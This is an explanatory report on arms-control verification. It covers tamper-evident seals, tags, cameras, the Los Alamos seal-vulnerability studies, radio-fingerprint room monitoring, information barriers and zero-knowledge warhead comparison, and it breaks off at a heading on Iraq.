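The experts at the 2002 workshop thought that one or two challenge inspections a year would be healthy for the convention and that the first was long overdue. They warned that a baseless request could do as much damage as never making one. An annual quota like the European treaty's might make requests seem less hostile, but the convention's members, including those with the most to hide, would have to agree to it.

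## How can inspectors trust seals, cameras and instruments left in the other side's hands?

After inspectors leave a site, their knowledge of it starts to go out of date. If they counted 100 casks of spent fuel in March, they need a reason to believe in September that the same fuel is still there. Measuring everything again would take too long, so they leave seals on the casks and cameras on the walls, and check them on the next visit.

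The inspected party may have months alone with the equipment. Johnston, Warner and colleagues (2005), in *Nuclear safeguards and security*, call this a "backwards" security problem. A bank uses its own vault and guards to keep out a few thieves, whereas in treaty monitoring the suspected cheat owns the building, employs the guards and can draw on a whole state's laboratories. Johnston's team, at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, complained that governments used much the same technology and experts for both problems.

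### Why inspectors settle for evidence

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines three kinds of protection. Tamper-resistant equipment is hard to interfere with. Tamper-evident equipment may be easy to open, but an inspector can quickly see that someone has opened it, as with the foil under the lid of a medicine bottle. Tamper-responding equipment reacts to interference, for instance by erasing the secret key it uses to sign data.

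Arms inspectors rely mostly on tamper evidence because no lock would hold for months against a state working undisturbed in its own building. A seal only has to leave inspectors reliable evidence of tampering, and their governments then decide what to do about it. Parts that respond to tampering are useful inside cameras and electronic seals because they can erase the keys stored there, and O'Gara and colleagues suggest them for enclosures around AI chips. But these parts usually need power, and a false alarm can disable a working instrument.

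Tamper evidence deters only a party that minds being caught. A government that has decided to abandon a treaty can cut every seal. The inspectors will find out, which is useful, but the seals will not have protected the material.

### The life of a metal seal

The IAEA's traditional seal, in use since the 1960s, is a copper and brass device no larger than a coin. Its base and cap snap together around the ends of a wire. White, Parada and colleagues (2024) explain in *Puck Passive Loop Seal* that staff number each seal and scratch a random pattern into the metal by hand before it leaves the IAEA's headquarters in Vienna. Staff also keep an image of the marks. The scratches, which are on the inside of the closed seal, are much harder to reproduce than the number.

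At the plant, an inspector threads the wire through the fittings on a cask or hatch so that nobody can open it without cutting the wire or opening the seal. The inspector then closes the single-use seal. Wagman's *Small device, big effect* describes the return visit, which may be years later. The inspector examines the wire and the container, cuts the wire, and fits a new seal if the material still needs one. The inspector then takes the old wire and seal back to Vienna, where specialists open the seal, look for damage and compare the scratches with the original image.

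The IAEA verified more than 17,000 passive seals (those that need no power) in 2021. Examining metal seals at headquarters keeps the most demanding part of the check away from the inspected party but delays the result. The delay matters most for plutonium metal, because it can be made into weapon components quickly.

White and colleagues recommend replacing seals regularly, even if they look sound, because the longer a seal stays in place, the more time a cheat has to plan an attack. Keeping the same design for a long time also gives states more time to study it, and the metal seal had been in use for more than 45 years.

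Inspectors can't always handle the seals themselves. The IAEA lets plant operators fit a seal or remove it, but not both, according to *Developing reliable safeguards seals for application verification and removal* (2017), so an inspector has to be present for the other step. At Sweden's planned spent-fuel repository, that would mean roughly daily work for several decades. A mistake there would be permanent, because nobody could check a canister again once it was underground.

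In disarmament, the host may refuse to let foreigners touch a weapon or its container, so inspectors have to watch the host's staff fit the seal. Johnston and colleagues found that seal makers had rarely allowed for a dishonest installer. They recommend strict rules for fitting and removing seals, including a requirement to keep the used parts for examination.

### Seals that inspectors can check on the spot

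The IAEA also uses seals that give an answer at the plant. The table compares the main types.

| Seal | How the inspector checks it | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metal cap | Specialists in Vienna examine it after removal | Cheap, simple and needs no power | The result comes late, and the seal works only once |
| Fibre-optic (COBRA) | Closing the seal cuts some fibres at random; the inspector photographs the resulting pattern of light and compares it with an earlier photograph | The inspector can check it without removing it | It does not record when an opening occurred |
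| Electronic (EOSS) | The seal sends light through a fibre loop and logs each opening and closing, with the time | Operators can open and close it, and the IAEA can read the log remotely | It needs a battery and secure electronics |
| Field verifiable passive seal | The inspector photographs its etched pattern and compares it with three reference photographs | It needs no tools, power or trip to Vienna | It does not record when an opening occurred |

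An electronic seal suits a door that staff use often, because inspectors can compare its log with the operator's account of each opening. A passive seal is enough for a cask that should stay shut for ten years, because any opening is suspicious.

The field verifiable seal, the newest of the four, is made of aluminium and polycarbonate. The IAEA first produced it for pilot use, with wider deployment planned from 2023. Wagman reported that it would eventually replace all the metal cap seals. Inspectors will get results sooner, but they will depend more on the camera and software they carry, so the IAEA has to protect those as well.

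White and colleagues, at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, have tried to make tampering more obvious. Their prototype seal, the Puck, is a clear plastic disc filled with coloured beads that turn black when air gets in. The random arrangement of the beads also identifies the individual disc. Of 83 Pucks assembled for testing, one changed colour before use and four more did so when the team inserted the wire. An inspector could discard those five. Pucks with openings for a wire also darkened with age, which is a more serious problem for a seal that has to last for years. After three or four months, some were dark enough for an inspector to mistake them for tampered seals. Changes to the design had not solved this.

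### Tags and missile counts

A seal shows whether someone has opened a container, while a tag identifies the object itself so that the owner can't pass off one item as another. Sandia developed the reflective-particle tag for arms control towards the end of the Cold War. Technicians paint a patch of clear resin containing tiny reflective crystals onto the object. The crystals settle at random angles, so each direction of lighting produces a different pattern of bright points. Inspectors photograph the patch under light from several directions, then photograph it again on a later visit and compare the images. Even the tag's maker could not easily produce a second patch that matched under light from every direction.

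Tags can make a numerical limit much easier to check. Suppose a treaty allows 500 mobile missiles and an inspector finds 40 at a base. Without tags, the inspector would need to know where all the others are to tell whether those 40 belong to the permitted 500. If every permitted missile has a tag, any missile without one is a violation, wherever the inspector finds it. The inspector still has to see the illegal missile, so tags don't help with one that stays in an undeclared tunnel.

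New START used a simpler form of identification. Each side gave its missiles and bombers unique serial numbers and notified the other of changes. The numbers were far easier to copy than a reflective tag, but to go undetected, a false number also had to be consistent with years of declarations, inspections and satellite images.

### Cameras and signed pictures

Cameras show what happened between visits. In 2016 the IAEA was collecting data from more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 400 radiation and other sensors. They can record a long operation, such as the refuelling of a reactor over several weeks, without an inspector having to stay throughout.

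Inspectors must be able to tell whether anyone has altered a camera's pictures. A modern safeguards camera computes a digital signature for each picture, using a secret key stored inside the camera. The inspectors' software checks the signature against the picture, and the check fails if anyone has changed even one pixel. Encryption serves a separate purpose, which is to stop outsiders from viewing the pictures.

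A signature protects a picture only from the moment the camera signs it. It doesn't help if someone has obtained the key or tampered with the camera beforehand, so the IAEA also seals its cameras. Johnston, Timmons and Warner (2007), in *Protecting Nuclear Safeguards Monitoring Data from Tampering*, thought seals and standard encryption were not secure enough for international safeguards. They proposed a cipher based on a one-time pad, a stock of random digits, each used only once. For other measuring instruments, inspectors also have to confirm that the original reading was correct.

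If an instrument sends a message only when it detects an intruder, silence could mean that all is well or that the message never got through. Johnston and colleagues suggest that the instrument instead send a short "All OK" code at regular intervals. Only the inspectors know what the next code should be, and they investigate if it doesn't arrive.

### Watching the gate of a missile factory

Under the INF Treaty, inspectors could monitor what left a missile factory without seeing how it worked. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which had a longer range and a similar-looking first stage. The Soviet plant at Votkinsk had assembled the SS-20 and continued to assemble the SS-25, so American negotiators worried that SS-20s might leave the plant disguised as SS-25s.

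Up to 30 American inspectors lived at the Soviet plant at Votkinsk and watched its exits around the clock, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Magna, Utah. The Americans also patrolled the perimeter. Vehicles big enough to carry a banned missile had to stop at the gate, where the inspectors could measure the cargo and later X-ray the missile canisters. They had no right to enter the production halls.

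The treaty allowed this monitoring from 1988 to 2001. It worked because a missile stage is large and has to leave through a gate. It would be much weaker against something an employee could carry in a bag or send over a cable, and it could not reveal a second factory elsewhere.

### When the record breaks

Seals, tags, cameras and gate monitors help inspectors maintain continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record that an item has not changed since they last verified it. Inspectors can then rely on an old measurement instead of making a new one.

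Overlapping equipment limits how much inspectors have to remeasure when something fails. Suppose a hall contains 100 casks of spent fuel, each with its own seal, and a camera covers the whole room. If the camera stops for two weeks but every seal passes inspection, the inspectors can still rely on their earlier measurements. If one seal is damaged, the camera may show that a forklift hit it. If the camera fails and a seal is also broken, the inspectors have to measure the contents of that cask again.

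Without seals, the camera failure would put all 100 casks in doubt. If fuel were missing from only one, inspectors would have to measure almost all of them to be confident of finding it. A 1977 article in the IAEA Bulletin called re-establishing an inventory "a very costly and time-consuming task". Re-establishing an inventory also requires the state's cooperation, and in January 2026 the IAEA (2026) warned Iran that without declarations and access it could not rule out diversion.

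A new measurement can restore confidence in what is there now, but it cannot show what happened during the gap in monitoring. If material is missing, inspectors have to look for it elsewhere without a record of when it left.

### The tests at Los Alamos

All of this depends on seals that reveal tampering, and the best-known evidence is discouraging. In *Vulnerability assessment of passive tamper-indicating seals*, an early Los Alamos study, researchers found quick, low-tech ways to defeat all 79 designs they examined. Roger Johnston's team later extended the work to 244 seals, from cheap mechanical ones to electronic ones, with prices varying by a factor of 10,000.

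The team counted a seal as defeated only if someone could open and reseal it, or replace it, without the normal inspection revealing this. Johnston (2006), in *New Research on Tamper-Indicating Seals*, reported that the team could defeat all 244 seals. The table gives the results for the fastest attack on each seal.

| | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Time to carry out the attack | 1.4 minutes | 43 seconds |
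| Cost of tools and supplies | $78 | $5 |
| Extra cost of attacking another seal of the same design | 62 cents | 9 cents |
| Time to devise the attack | 2.3 hours | 12 minutes |

Expensive seals took little longer to defeat than cheap ones, with each extra dollar in price adding an average of 0.3 seconds. The group's 2005 paper said that at least 20 of the seals it had studied were in nuclear use somewhere in the world.

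The times are for one person who had already practised the attack, and becoming skilled often took much longer than devising the method. The evidence that attacks worked also varied. The team developed 393 attacks but tested only 14% on the people who used or inspected the seals, half of those in rigorous blind trials. For another 52%, users accepted after a demonstration or briefing that the attack would work. For the remaining 34%, the team relied on its own judgement.

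Johnston does not say how the IAEA's metal seal performed, and specialists in Vienna examine that seal more closely than a worker checks one on a utility meter. So the median of 43 seconds is a poor estimate of how long it would take to fool the IAEA. But a state would have far more time and money than Johnston's team, which found most of its methods within an afternoon. Inspectors should assume that a determined state can defeat a seal that nobody else is watching.

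### Better inspectors or better seals?

Johnston says 60% of the attacks had simple, inexpensive countermeasures, which more often involved changing how people fitted and inspected a seal than changing the seal itself. Another 27% had feasible countermeasures that were harder or more expensive. He wants inspectors to learn the weaknesses of the particular seal they use, practise on samples that have been attacked, and look for the most likely signs of tampering.

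This supports the view that training and procedure matter more than the device. A trained inspector may get more from a cheap seal than an untrained one gets from an expensive seal. Inspectors also have to be trustworthy. In 2005 Johnston and colleagues criticised the IAEA for doing few or no background checks on its staff, including inspectors.

Overlapping measures help too, because a cheat who can defeat a seal in a minute still has to do it without appearing on camera and then explain any missing material at the next measurement. But Johnston and colleagues thought that many surveillance devices, intrusion detectors and radiation monitors were also highly vulnerable to deception. Adding a weak camera to a weak seal may achieve little, especially if the same technicians have access to both.

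Johnston also argues for what his team calls "anti-evidence" seals. An ordinary seal has to preserve the signs of tampering until an inspector arrives, which gives a cheat time to remove them. An anti-evidence seal starts with secret information showing that nobody has opened it, and erases that information at the first intrusion. The cheat can't restore the information without knowing what it was. The team built one electronic version, the Time Trap, from less than $8 of parts. When someone opens the container, the device displays the time and a code for that minute, then erases the future codes. An inspector who reports the right code also proves that he checked the seal.

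The idea addresses a real weakness, but Johnston was assessing his own team's invention, and his 2006 article reports no attacks on it like those on the 244 ordinary seals.

Weak equipment can still be useful if it gets inspectors into a nuclear facility. *Security Theater in Future Arms Control Regimes* points out that inspectors may learn a great deal from looking around and talking to staff. This is a reasonable argument for accepting poor seals at the start of a new agreement, but doing so becomes dangerous if governments later treat those seals as strong evidence that nobody has moved the material.

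### Taking the fingerprint of a room

A newer method treats the whole room as the seal. *Remote inspection of adversary-controlled environments* (Tobisch, Philippe and colleagues, 2023) proposes it for stored nuclear warheads, which, according to the paper, make up about 70% of the world's stockpile and lie outside existing agreements. Owners don't want cameras or regular visitors in the storage bunkers.

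In this method, one antenna sends a radio signal into a room and another measures what arrives after the waves have reflected off the walls and everything inside. If someone moves an object, the measurement changes. The inspectors also install a set of rotating mirrors to stop the host from replaying an old measurement. Each arrangement of the mirrors produces a different result, so the inspectors can use a new arrangement each time they check the room.

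During one visit, the inspectors set the mirrors at random many times and secretly record the measurement for each arrangement. They then seal the room and leave. Perhaps every minute, they send the host an arrangement, and the host must quickly return the measurement. If it closely matches the secret record, the inspectors conclude that nothing has moved. They use each arrangement only once. They can also mix in arrangements for which they have no record, because the host can't tell which answers they can check.

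The team tested the idea in a steel container six metres long, holding empty drums and 20 mirrors. Each measurement took about 0.4 seconds and covered 100 radio frequencies. Over four weeks, repeated measurements with the same mirror arrangement differed much less than measurements with different arrangements. Moving a drum by about one millimetre detectably changed the signal, and moving it by about 7.5 millimetres changed the signal as much as removing the drum.

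A cheating host could try to measure every mirror arrangement in advance and answer from the recorded results. With 20 mirrors, each with about eight distinguishable positions, there are at least 8^20, or about 10^18, arrangements. At 0.4 seconds each, measuring them all would take more than ten billion years. The team also estimated that a full computer simulation of the room would be about a thousand times larger than the largest possible at the time.

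Machine learning is a more realistic threat, because a model doesn't need every answer to predict new ones. The team trained a neural network on about a million measurements, and its predictions failed to fool the inspectors when the room had 16 to 20 mirrors. But its errors shrank steadily as the data grew. Extrapolating from that trend, the team estimated that about 11 million measurements, or eight weeks of continuous recording, would be enough to break the 20-mirror system. Eight weeks of security is too short for a treaty meant to last for years. Adding mirrors would increase the data needed, but the estimate assumes that better learning methods will bring only modest gains.

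The inspectors also need a large stock of secret answers. To check one every minute for a year, they would have to record about 526,000 during their visit, which would take around 58 hours. Mixing in questions whose answers they can't check would make the stock last longer, but fewer of the questions would be real tests.

The method can show only that the room has not changed since the inspectors left, so they still have to establish during the first visit that the objects inside are warheads. The experiment used empty drums in an indoor laboratory for four weeks, so it provides little evidence of how often vibration, ageing equipment or the weather would cause false alarms in a working bunker. Warheads also need maintenance. Each time the owner removed one for servicing, the old fingerprint would be useless, and the inspectors would have to come back, verify the contents and record the room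 again.

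## How can a secret be checked without being revealed?

Before inspectors can seal a room full of warheads, they have to confirm that the objects in it are warheads. They could measure the radiation the objects emit, but a detailed measurement can reveal a warhead's contents and construction. Managed access, which lets a host cover secret equipment, doesn't solve this problem because the secret object is the one the inspectors need to check.

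### Inspections that help an enemy

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, see the same problem as the main obstacle to arms control in general. In their account, an arms race is expensive for both sides, so both could gain by agreeing to limits. But a state will keep to the limits only if the other side is likely enough to detect cheating and respond. Where satellites and spies can't make detection likely enough, the state has to admit inspectors. Inspectors who come to count missiles may also learn where the air defences are weak, and their government may then prefer an attack or an arms build-up to the agreement.

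Monitoring has to reveal enough to deter cheating without revealing so much that it invites an attack. If no level of monitoring meets both conditions, the two sides can't reach a workable agreement, even though both would be better off with one.

In simplified form, leaving out the discounting of future gains, cheating doesn't pay if

(λ + τ(1 − λ))S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort to build weapons succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitoring detects the effort if it hasn't yet succeeded. S is the largest reward the other side can offer for compliance, G is what the new weapons would be worth compared with being punished, and k is the cost of the effort. The cheating side loses the reward if monitoring detects the effort, or if the effort succeeds and the weapons become known.

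Suppose the effort costs 1 unit and has a 20% chance of success, the weapons are worth 50 units, and the reward is worth 20. Monitoring must then detect the effort at least 31% of the time. If inspectors who saw enough to have even a 20% chance of detecting it would already have learned how to attack the country safely, no agreement is possible. But if a better instrument protected the other secrets up to a 50% chance of detection, any chance from 31% to 50% would allow an agreement.

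The model also implies that if monitoring revealed nothing except cheating, the two sides could always make a deal, however tempting cheating was. With perfect monitoring, the other side would learn of a violation at once and be no worse off than without an agreement. This assumes that a state could open itself enough to make detection certain. The long delays in chemical challenge inspections suggest that real agreements will fall well short of certainty.

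Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is Coe and Vaynman's clearest example. The office that concealed Iraq's weapons programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, and his palaces were large enough to hide weapons work. Inspecting them could have helped the United States, which was supporting attempts to overthrow him. American officials took his obstruction as evidence that he was hiding weapons. Between the world wars, Britain had reason to resist inspections of its land and air forces because they would have shown how few supplies it had.

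Baker is more optimistic about secrecy. Nearly all states have told inspectors where their nuclear energy facilities are, and the United States and the Soviet Union even shared the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. Vaynman argues in a later book that leadership changes and social unrest can also make agreements possible, including some with intensive verification. The trade-off between transparency and security is a serious obstacle, but governments sometimes accept the risk.

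### Missile silos and biology

Some technologies make the trade-off much worse than others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves. It assesses how easily an observer can distinguish military uses from civilian ones, and how widely the technology is used in the armed forces and the civilian economy. Inspectors need to see more when the uses look alike, and they are more likely to come across unrelated secrets when the technology is widely used.

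| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military and civilian uses are easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles since about 1970: agreements with several kinds of monitoring | Warships and aircraft: agreements that rely on intelligence or limited inspections |
| Military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart | Nuclear technology: intrusive inspections of a narrow set of sites | Biotechnology since the 1950s, cyber weapons, drones: almost no agreements |

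In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on long-range missiles. Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites, so the United States wanted to inspect both, but the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s, missiles stood in underground silos while space rockets still took off from large, well-known launch centres. The United States stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits that each could check by satellite.

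Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for this change, while Vaynman and Volpe credit the growing difference between the rockets. American intelligence had already identified the main Soviet space launch facilities by 1962, which suggests better pictures alone would not have been enough. But silos are useful to an inspector only if they are visible from above, so both developments probably mattered.

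The same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, as War on the Rocks points out. Inspectors would have to look closely to tell which, and the plant may contain valuable commercial secrets. States banned biological weapons in a 1972 convention but never created a standing system to verify the ban. Vaynman and Volpe count this as support for their theory, but it fits imperfectly because states did reach an agreement. The theory better explains why the convention has no inspectors, though disputes over export controls and research on defences against biological weapons also played a part.

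Nuclear technology is hard to classify as peaceful or military, but it has few uses besides power generation and bombs. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors working for the IAEA would steal industrial secrets from nuclear plants. They mentioned no risk to the rest of their armed forces, and West Germany accepted inspections.

### Counting neutrons through a missile canister

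Mobile missiles can move at night and hide from satellites, so the INF Treaty needed inspectors. The United States first proposed letting them go almost anywhere at any time. It later decided it couldn't accept such inspections itself, and the CIA recommended no inspections at all. Coe and Vaynman argue that the treaty became possible after the Americans devised narrower checks and Soviet leaders concluded that their generals were mostly protecting bureaucratic excess and incompetence.

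One of these checks concerned the SS-25, a permitted Soviet missile whose first stage resembled that of the banned SS-20. The treaty allowed a new missile to use a stage "outwardly similar to, but not interchangeable with" a banned one (text printed in the Los Angeles Times, 1987). The Soviet Union planned to turn some SS-20 bases into SS-25 bases, where the missiles would sit in sealed canisters. Inspectors could not tell by looking at a canister which missile was inside.

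The banned SS-20 missile carried three warheads and the permitted SS-25 only one. Nuclear warheads emit neutrons, which pass through a canister wall, so inspectors could tell the two missiles apart without opening the canister. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* describes the procedure. In the summer of 1989, an American team took benchmark readings at an SS-20 base and an SS-25 base, and its Soviet escorts confirmed the results. At later inspections, both sides recorded the readings and compared them with the benchmark. If a reading was within 50% of it, the inspectors accepted that the missile was permitted. Otherwise, the Soviet side had to open the canister.

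Suppose an SS-25 gave a benchmark of 100 counts at a certain distance. An SS-20 with three similar warheads would give roughly 300, well above the limit of 150. A cheat could try to shield two of the warheads, so the inspectors also had the right to choose one canister at random and have it opened. At a base with nine canisters, they would have had an 11% chance of choosing a single disguised SS-20.

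The measurement revealed very little because the equipment only counted neutrons. According to the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, the body that oversaw the later START treaty, each set of equipment had two helium-3 detectors surrounded by polyethylene. The plastic slows the neutrons so that the gas can register them. The equipment did not produce an image of the warheads or identify their materials.

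The United States and Russia later used the same method under START and New START to answer the easier question of whether an object on a missile was non-nuclear, as the inspected state claimed. Inspectors measured the neutrons around the object. Under the New START rule quoted in *Neutron and Gamma Measurements During a Verification Exercise in Switzerland* (2023), the object passed if the average reading was no higher than an agreed comparison number. An honest state risks little by allowing this measurement, because an object with no nuclear material has no nuclear secrets to reveal.

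Neutron counts can miss highly enriched uranium, which emits few neutrons, so a 2023 exercise at Menzingen in Switzerland added gamma-ray measurements. The United Nations disarmament institute (UNIDIR) based the exercise on an imagined agreement to remove all nuclear weapons from storage sites near certain military bases, according to its *Menzingen Verification Experiment Report* (2023). Inspectors tested whether objects at such a site were non-nuclear, using a device that showed a minimal result and stored no data.

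### Information barriers

Proving that an object is a nuclear warhead is much harder. Any strong enough neutron source can imitate a warhead's neutron count, so inspectors need a more detailed measurement. Plutonium and uranium emit gamma rays at characteristic energies, which inspectors can use to identify the isotopes present and their proportions. Sandia National Laboratories' *Radiography and Radiation Signatures & Detection* describes imaging systems that can confirm how nuclear material is distributed inside an object. No country would want a foreign inspector to see such an image of one of its warheads.

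An information barrier is hardware and software that makes the detailed measurement but shows only an agreed result, such as a green light for yes or a red one for no. Designers have to choose between two kinds of yes-or-no test.

One option is to check attributes, which are general properties that any warhead of a certain kind should have. In the late 1990s the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on a system that would check whether a container held plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapon-grade and whether there was more than an agreed minimum. This method needs no reference warhead, but a state could pass the test by putting a lump of weapon-grade plutonium in the container and keeping the real warhead.

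Even yes-or-no answers can reveal a secret if the inspector can ask repeatedly. If a warhead passes a test for at least three kilograms of plutonium and fails one for at least four, the inspector knows the plutonium's mass to within a kilogram. Ten well-chosen questions could narrow the mass to one of 1,024 ranges. The two sides therefore have to fix the test's threshold in advance and prevent anyone from changing it.

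Inspectors can instead compare each object with a template, the measured signature of a warhead that both sides accept as genuine. A fake has to match the template in every property the instrument measures, so a lump of plutonium is no longer enough to pass. But somebody has to store the template, which is itself a detailed secret, and the inspectors need a reason to believe that the original warhead was real.

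Inspectors could choose the template warhead at random from missiles on duty, with little warning. A state that relies on those missiles to deter an attack is unlikely to fill many of them with dummies. If one in ten warheads were a dummy and inspectors chose three at random, all three would be dummies only about 0.1% of the time, and a mixture of real and dummy warheads would not match. The inspectors would then have to keep the chosen warheads under seal until they were measured. This method assumes that the state acts sensibly, and it provides weaker evidence for old warheads in storage, which the owner doesn't need to keep in working order.

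### Who handles the device last?

An information barrier has to satisfy both the inspector and the host, who distrust each other. Authentication gives the inspector confidence that the device reports accurately, and certification gives the host confidence that it is safe near a warhead and won't leak secrets. If the inspector brings the device to the warhead without the host examining it first, it could contain a hidden recorder. If the host takes it away to look for one, the host could change the software so that the green light for a pass always comes on.

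Before first using radiation equipment under the START treaty, the inspecting side had to provide the other side with one of each item for purchase or examination, except the radioactive source used for calibration, according to the US State Department's *Procedures for the Use of Radiation Detection Equipment*. When the Americans developed a new neutron detector for New START, Russian experts examined it for 30 days, according to Sandia Lab News' *New radiation detectors developed at Sandia used for New START inspections*. This was good enough for a device that only counted neutrons, but a device that took a full gamma spectrum and had to keep it secret would be much harder to check.

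Joint design removes some of the suspicion. If engineers from both countries agree on the drawings, parts and software, each side knows what the finished device should look like. They still have to confirm that the device used in the inspection matches the agreed design.

To guard against a tampered device, the two sides can build several copies and choose among them at random. If there are ten, the inspector picks one to use on the warhead and takes the other nine home to dismantle. The used one must stay behind because it may contain secrets. A host that altered one device has a 10% chance that the inspector will use it, and a host that altered more is certain to leave at least one for the inspector to find. If the two sides repeat the procedure with ten new devices, the host's chance of cheating successfully both times is 1%. The host can also ask for a random share to dismantle, but the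 inspector can't check those devices.

An information barrier works only if the inspector can recognise an altered device. A modern processor has billions of transistors, which leaves room to hide a change. Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser therefore built an information barrier around the 6502, a 1970s processor also used in the Apple II (*Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, 2019). The 6502 has only a few thousand transistors. It also went on sale long before anyone could have known it would be used to inspect warheads, so its manufacturer had no reason to sabotage it for this purpose.

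Old equipment can be hard to maintain. By the time Sandia replaced the original neutron detectors from the late 1980s, its staff were calling retired suppliers to ask for spare parts. A treaty that depends on 1970s processors would need a large stock of them, which both sides would have to guard.

### What Britain and Norway learned

Britain and Norway began to test such ideas together in 2007. Britain has nuclear weapons and Norway doesn't, so they wanted to find out whether a non-nuclear state could help verify disarmament without learning how to make a bomb. In a 2009 exercise they swapped roles, with Norwegians playing the hosts, from the fictional nuclear state of Torland, and the British playing inspectors from non-nuclear Luvania. The mock weapon contained radioactive cobalt instead of plutonium, and the inspectors followed it through a pretend dismantlement with seals, cameras and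 radiation measurements.

The exercise showed that inspectors could follow an object through sensitive buildings while the hosts controlled what they saw. The two countries also developed a prototype information barrier with a germanium gamma-ray detector and red and green lights. Their work is evidence that a nuclear and a non-nuclear state can design such a device together without sharing weapon secrets.

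The project is weaker evidence about deception because Britain and Norway are allies, and neither had a real warhead to hide. It also left the inspectors with the two difficult problems already described: how to know that the object at the start was a genuine weapon, and how to trust a device after the hosts had been alone with it.

### A comparison that never records the secret

An information barrier measures a secret and then hides it. In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to avoid recording the secret at all. They borrowed from cryptography the idea of a zero-knowledge proof, in which one person convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

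In their method, a beam of neutrons passes through the object and hits an array of detectors behind it. Dense parts stop more neutrons, so the counts would normally form an image of the warhead. To prevent this, the host secretly preloads each detector with counts, chosen so that a genuine warhead brings every detector to the same total. The table gives an example with three detectors and an agreed total of 1,000.

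| Detector | Secret preload | Added by a genuine warhead | Total | Added by a fake | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 700 | 300 | 1,000 | 300 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 500 | 500 | 1,000 | 650 | 1,150 |
| 3 | 800 | 200 | 1,000 | 200 | 1,000 |

The inspector sees only the totals. If the warhead is genuine, they are all about 1,000, which reveals nothing about its design. The fake lets too many neutrons through to the second detector. Random variation in a count of 1,000 is typically about 32, so an excess of 150 is very unlikely to be chance.

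A dishonest host could prepare preloads that suit the fake, with 350 instead of 500 in the second detector. The inspector therefore measures both the template warhead and the new object, and randomly chooses which set of preloaded detectors to use for each. If the host has prepared one set for the real warhead and one for the fake, the inspector has a 50% chance of swapping them and exposing the fraud. The host's chance of escaping detection falls to about 3% after five independent repetitions and 0.1% after ten.

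The preloads must vary randomly too. If the first detector were preloaded with exactly 700 counts every time, only the 300 counts added during the measurement would vary, by about 17. An inspector who saw many results could use this small variation to work out how many neutrons had come through the warhead. The host therefore produces the preloads with a neutron source as well, so that the totals vary as any count of 1,000 would.

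The proposed detectors are tubes of gel containing tiny droplets that turn into bubbles when neutrons hit them. Anyone can count the bubbles without electronics, so neither side has to trust any software. But if the host uses the wrong preloads or puts the warhead in slightly the wrong place, the totals will differ and the inspector may learn something about the design. The method also proves only that two objects match, so its result is only as reliable as the template.

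### Later experiments

The 2014 proposal relied on computer simulations. Sébastien Philippe and colleagues, including Glaser and Goldston, then built a working version, described in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016). They tested it on arrangements of small aluminium and steel cubes. The bubble detectors gave a flat result when two arrangements matched and showed when they differed.

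A neutron image shows shape and density better than it shows which isotopes are present, so a cheat might replace bomb-grade uranium with a cheaper kind. A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tried an isotope-sensitive method. A beam of high-energy photons passes through the object, where each isotope removes photons at its own energies. The rest of the beam hits a foil containing a secret mixture of the same isotopes and makes the foil emit radiation at those energies. The inspector measures only this radiation, which depends on both the object and the secret mixture. In 2018 Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian reported that the method could distinguish a stand-in made with depleted uranium from fakes in which lead replaced the uranium.

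These experiments show that the physics works on simple objects in a laboratory. Real warheads of the same type are not identical, because they differ in age. Suppose a genuine warhead lets 5% more neutrons through to the first detector than the template does. In the example above, that is 15 extra counts, which would be lost in the random variation. With a hundred times as many neutrons, it would be 1,500 extra counts against a typical variation of 316, so the inspectors would raise a false alarm and learn how the two warheads differ. A longer measurement therefore catches subtler fakes but also makes innocent differences more visible.

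To decide how much variation to allow, engineers would have to measure many real warheads in their containers, which would require a nuclear state to take part. That state's security officials would also have to approve the use of the neutron or photon source near a weapon. The simple INF detector was used at missile bases because it required much less of both sides.

### Secrets that stored data may reveal later

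War on the Rocks turns the engineers' goal into a general requirement for treaties, which it calls filterability. The system should separate the answer about compliance from everything else, so that secrecy doesn't depend only on inspectors' promises to ignore what they have no right to know. The inspected party should also be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. The INF neutron measurement came close to meeting this requirement, since both sides recorded the same counts. War on the Rocks describes filterability against a hostile state as unproven for AI data centres, where inspectors would need to check workloads without seeing them.

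It warns that how much a measurement reveals depends on who analyses it. Brief reports that a data centre had kept within its limits might reveal how often a company runs experiments. Records of chip failures might show how reliable a country's computing is. Combined with satellite images, electricity use and job advertisements, these reports and records could reveal much more than any single report. The software that helps inspectors detect a forbidden training run can also help their government draw these other conclusions.

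A host therefore has to consider what a rival might learn from today's data in ten years, with better analytical tools. It can reduce the risk by insisting on instruments that store nothing, like the one at Menzingen. But inspectors would then have no old measurements to re-examine if they later discovered a new way of cheating.

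## What do known cases of cheating show?

Seals, samples and information barriers work on sites and objects that inspectors already know about. States that cheated on a large scale mostly did so elsewhere. Outsiders eventually discovered Iraq's and North Korea's nuclear programmes, Soviet biological weapons, Syria's chemical weapons and Iran's undeclared nuclear sites. South Africa, by contrast, gave up its nuclear weapons and then helped inspectors check its account.

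### Iraq before and after the Gulf War

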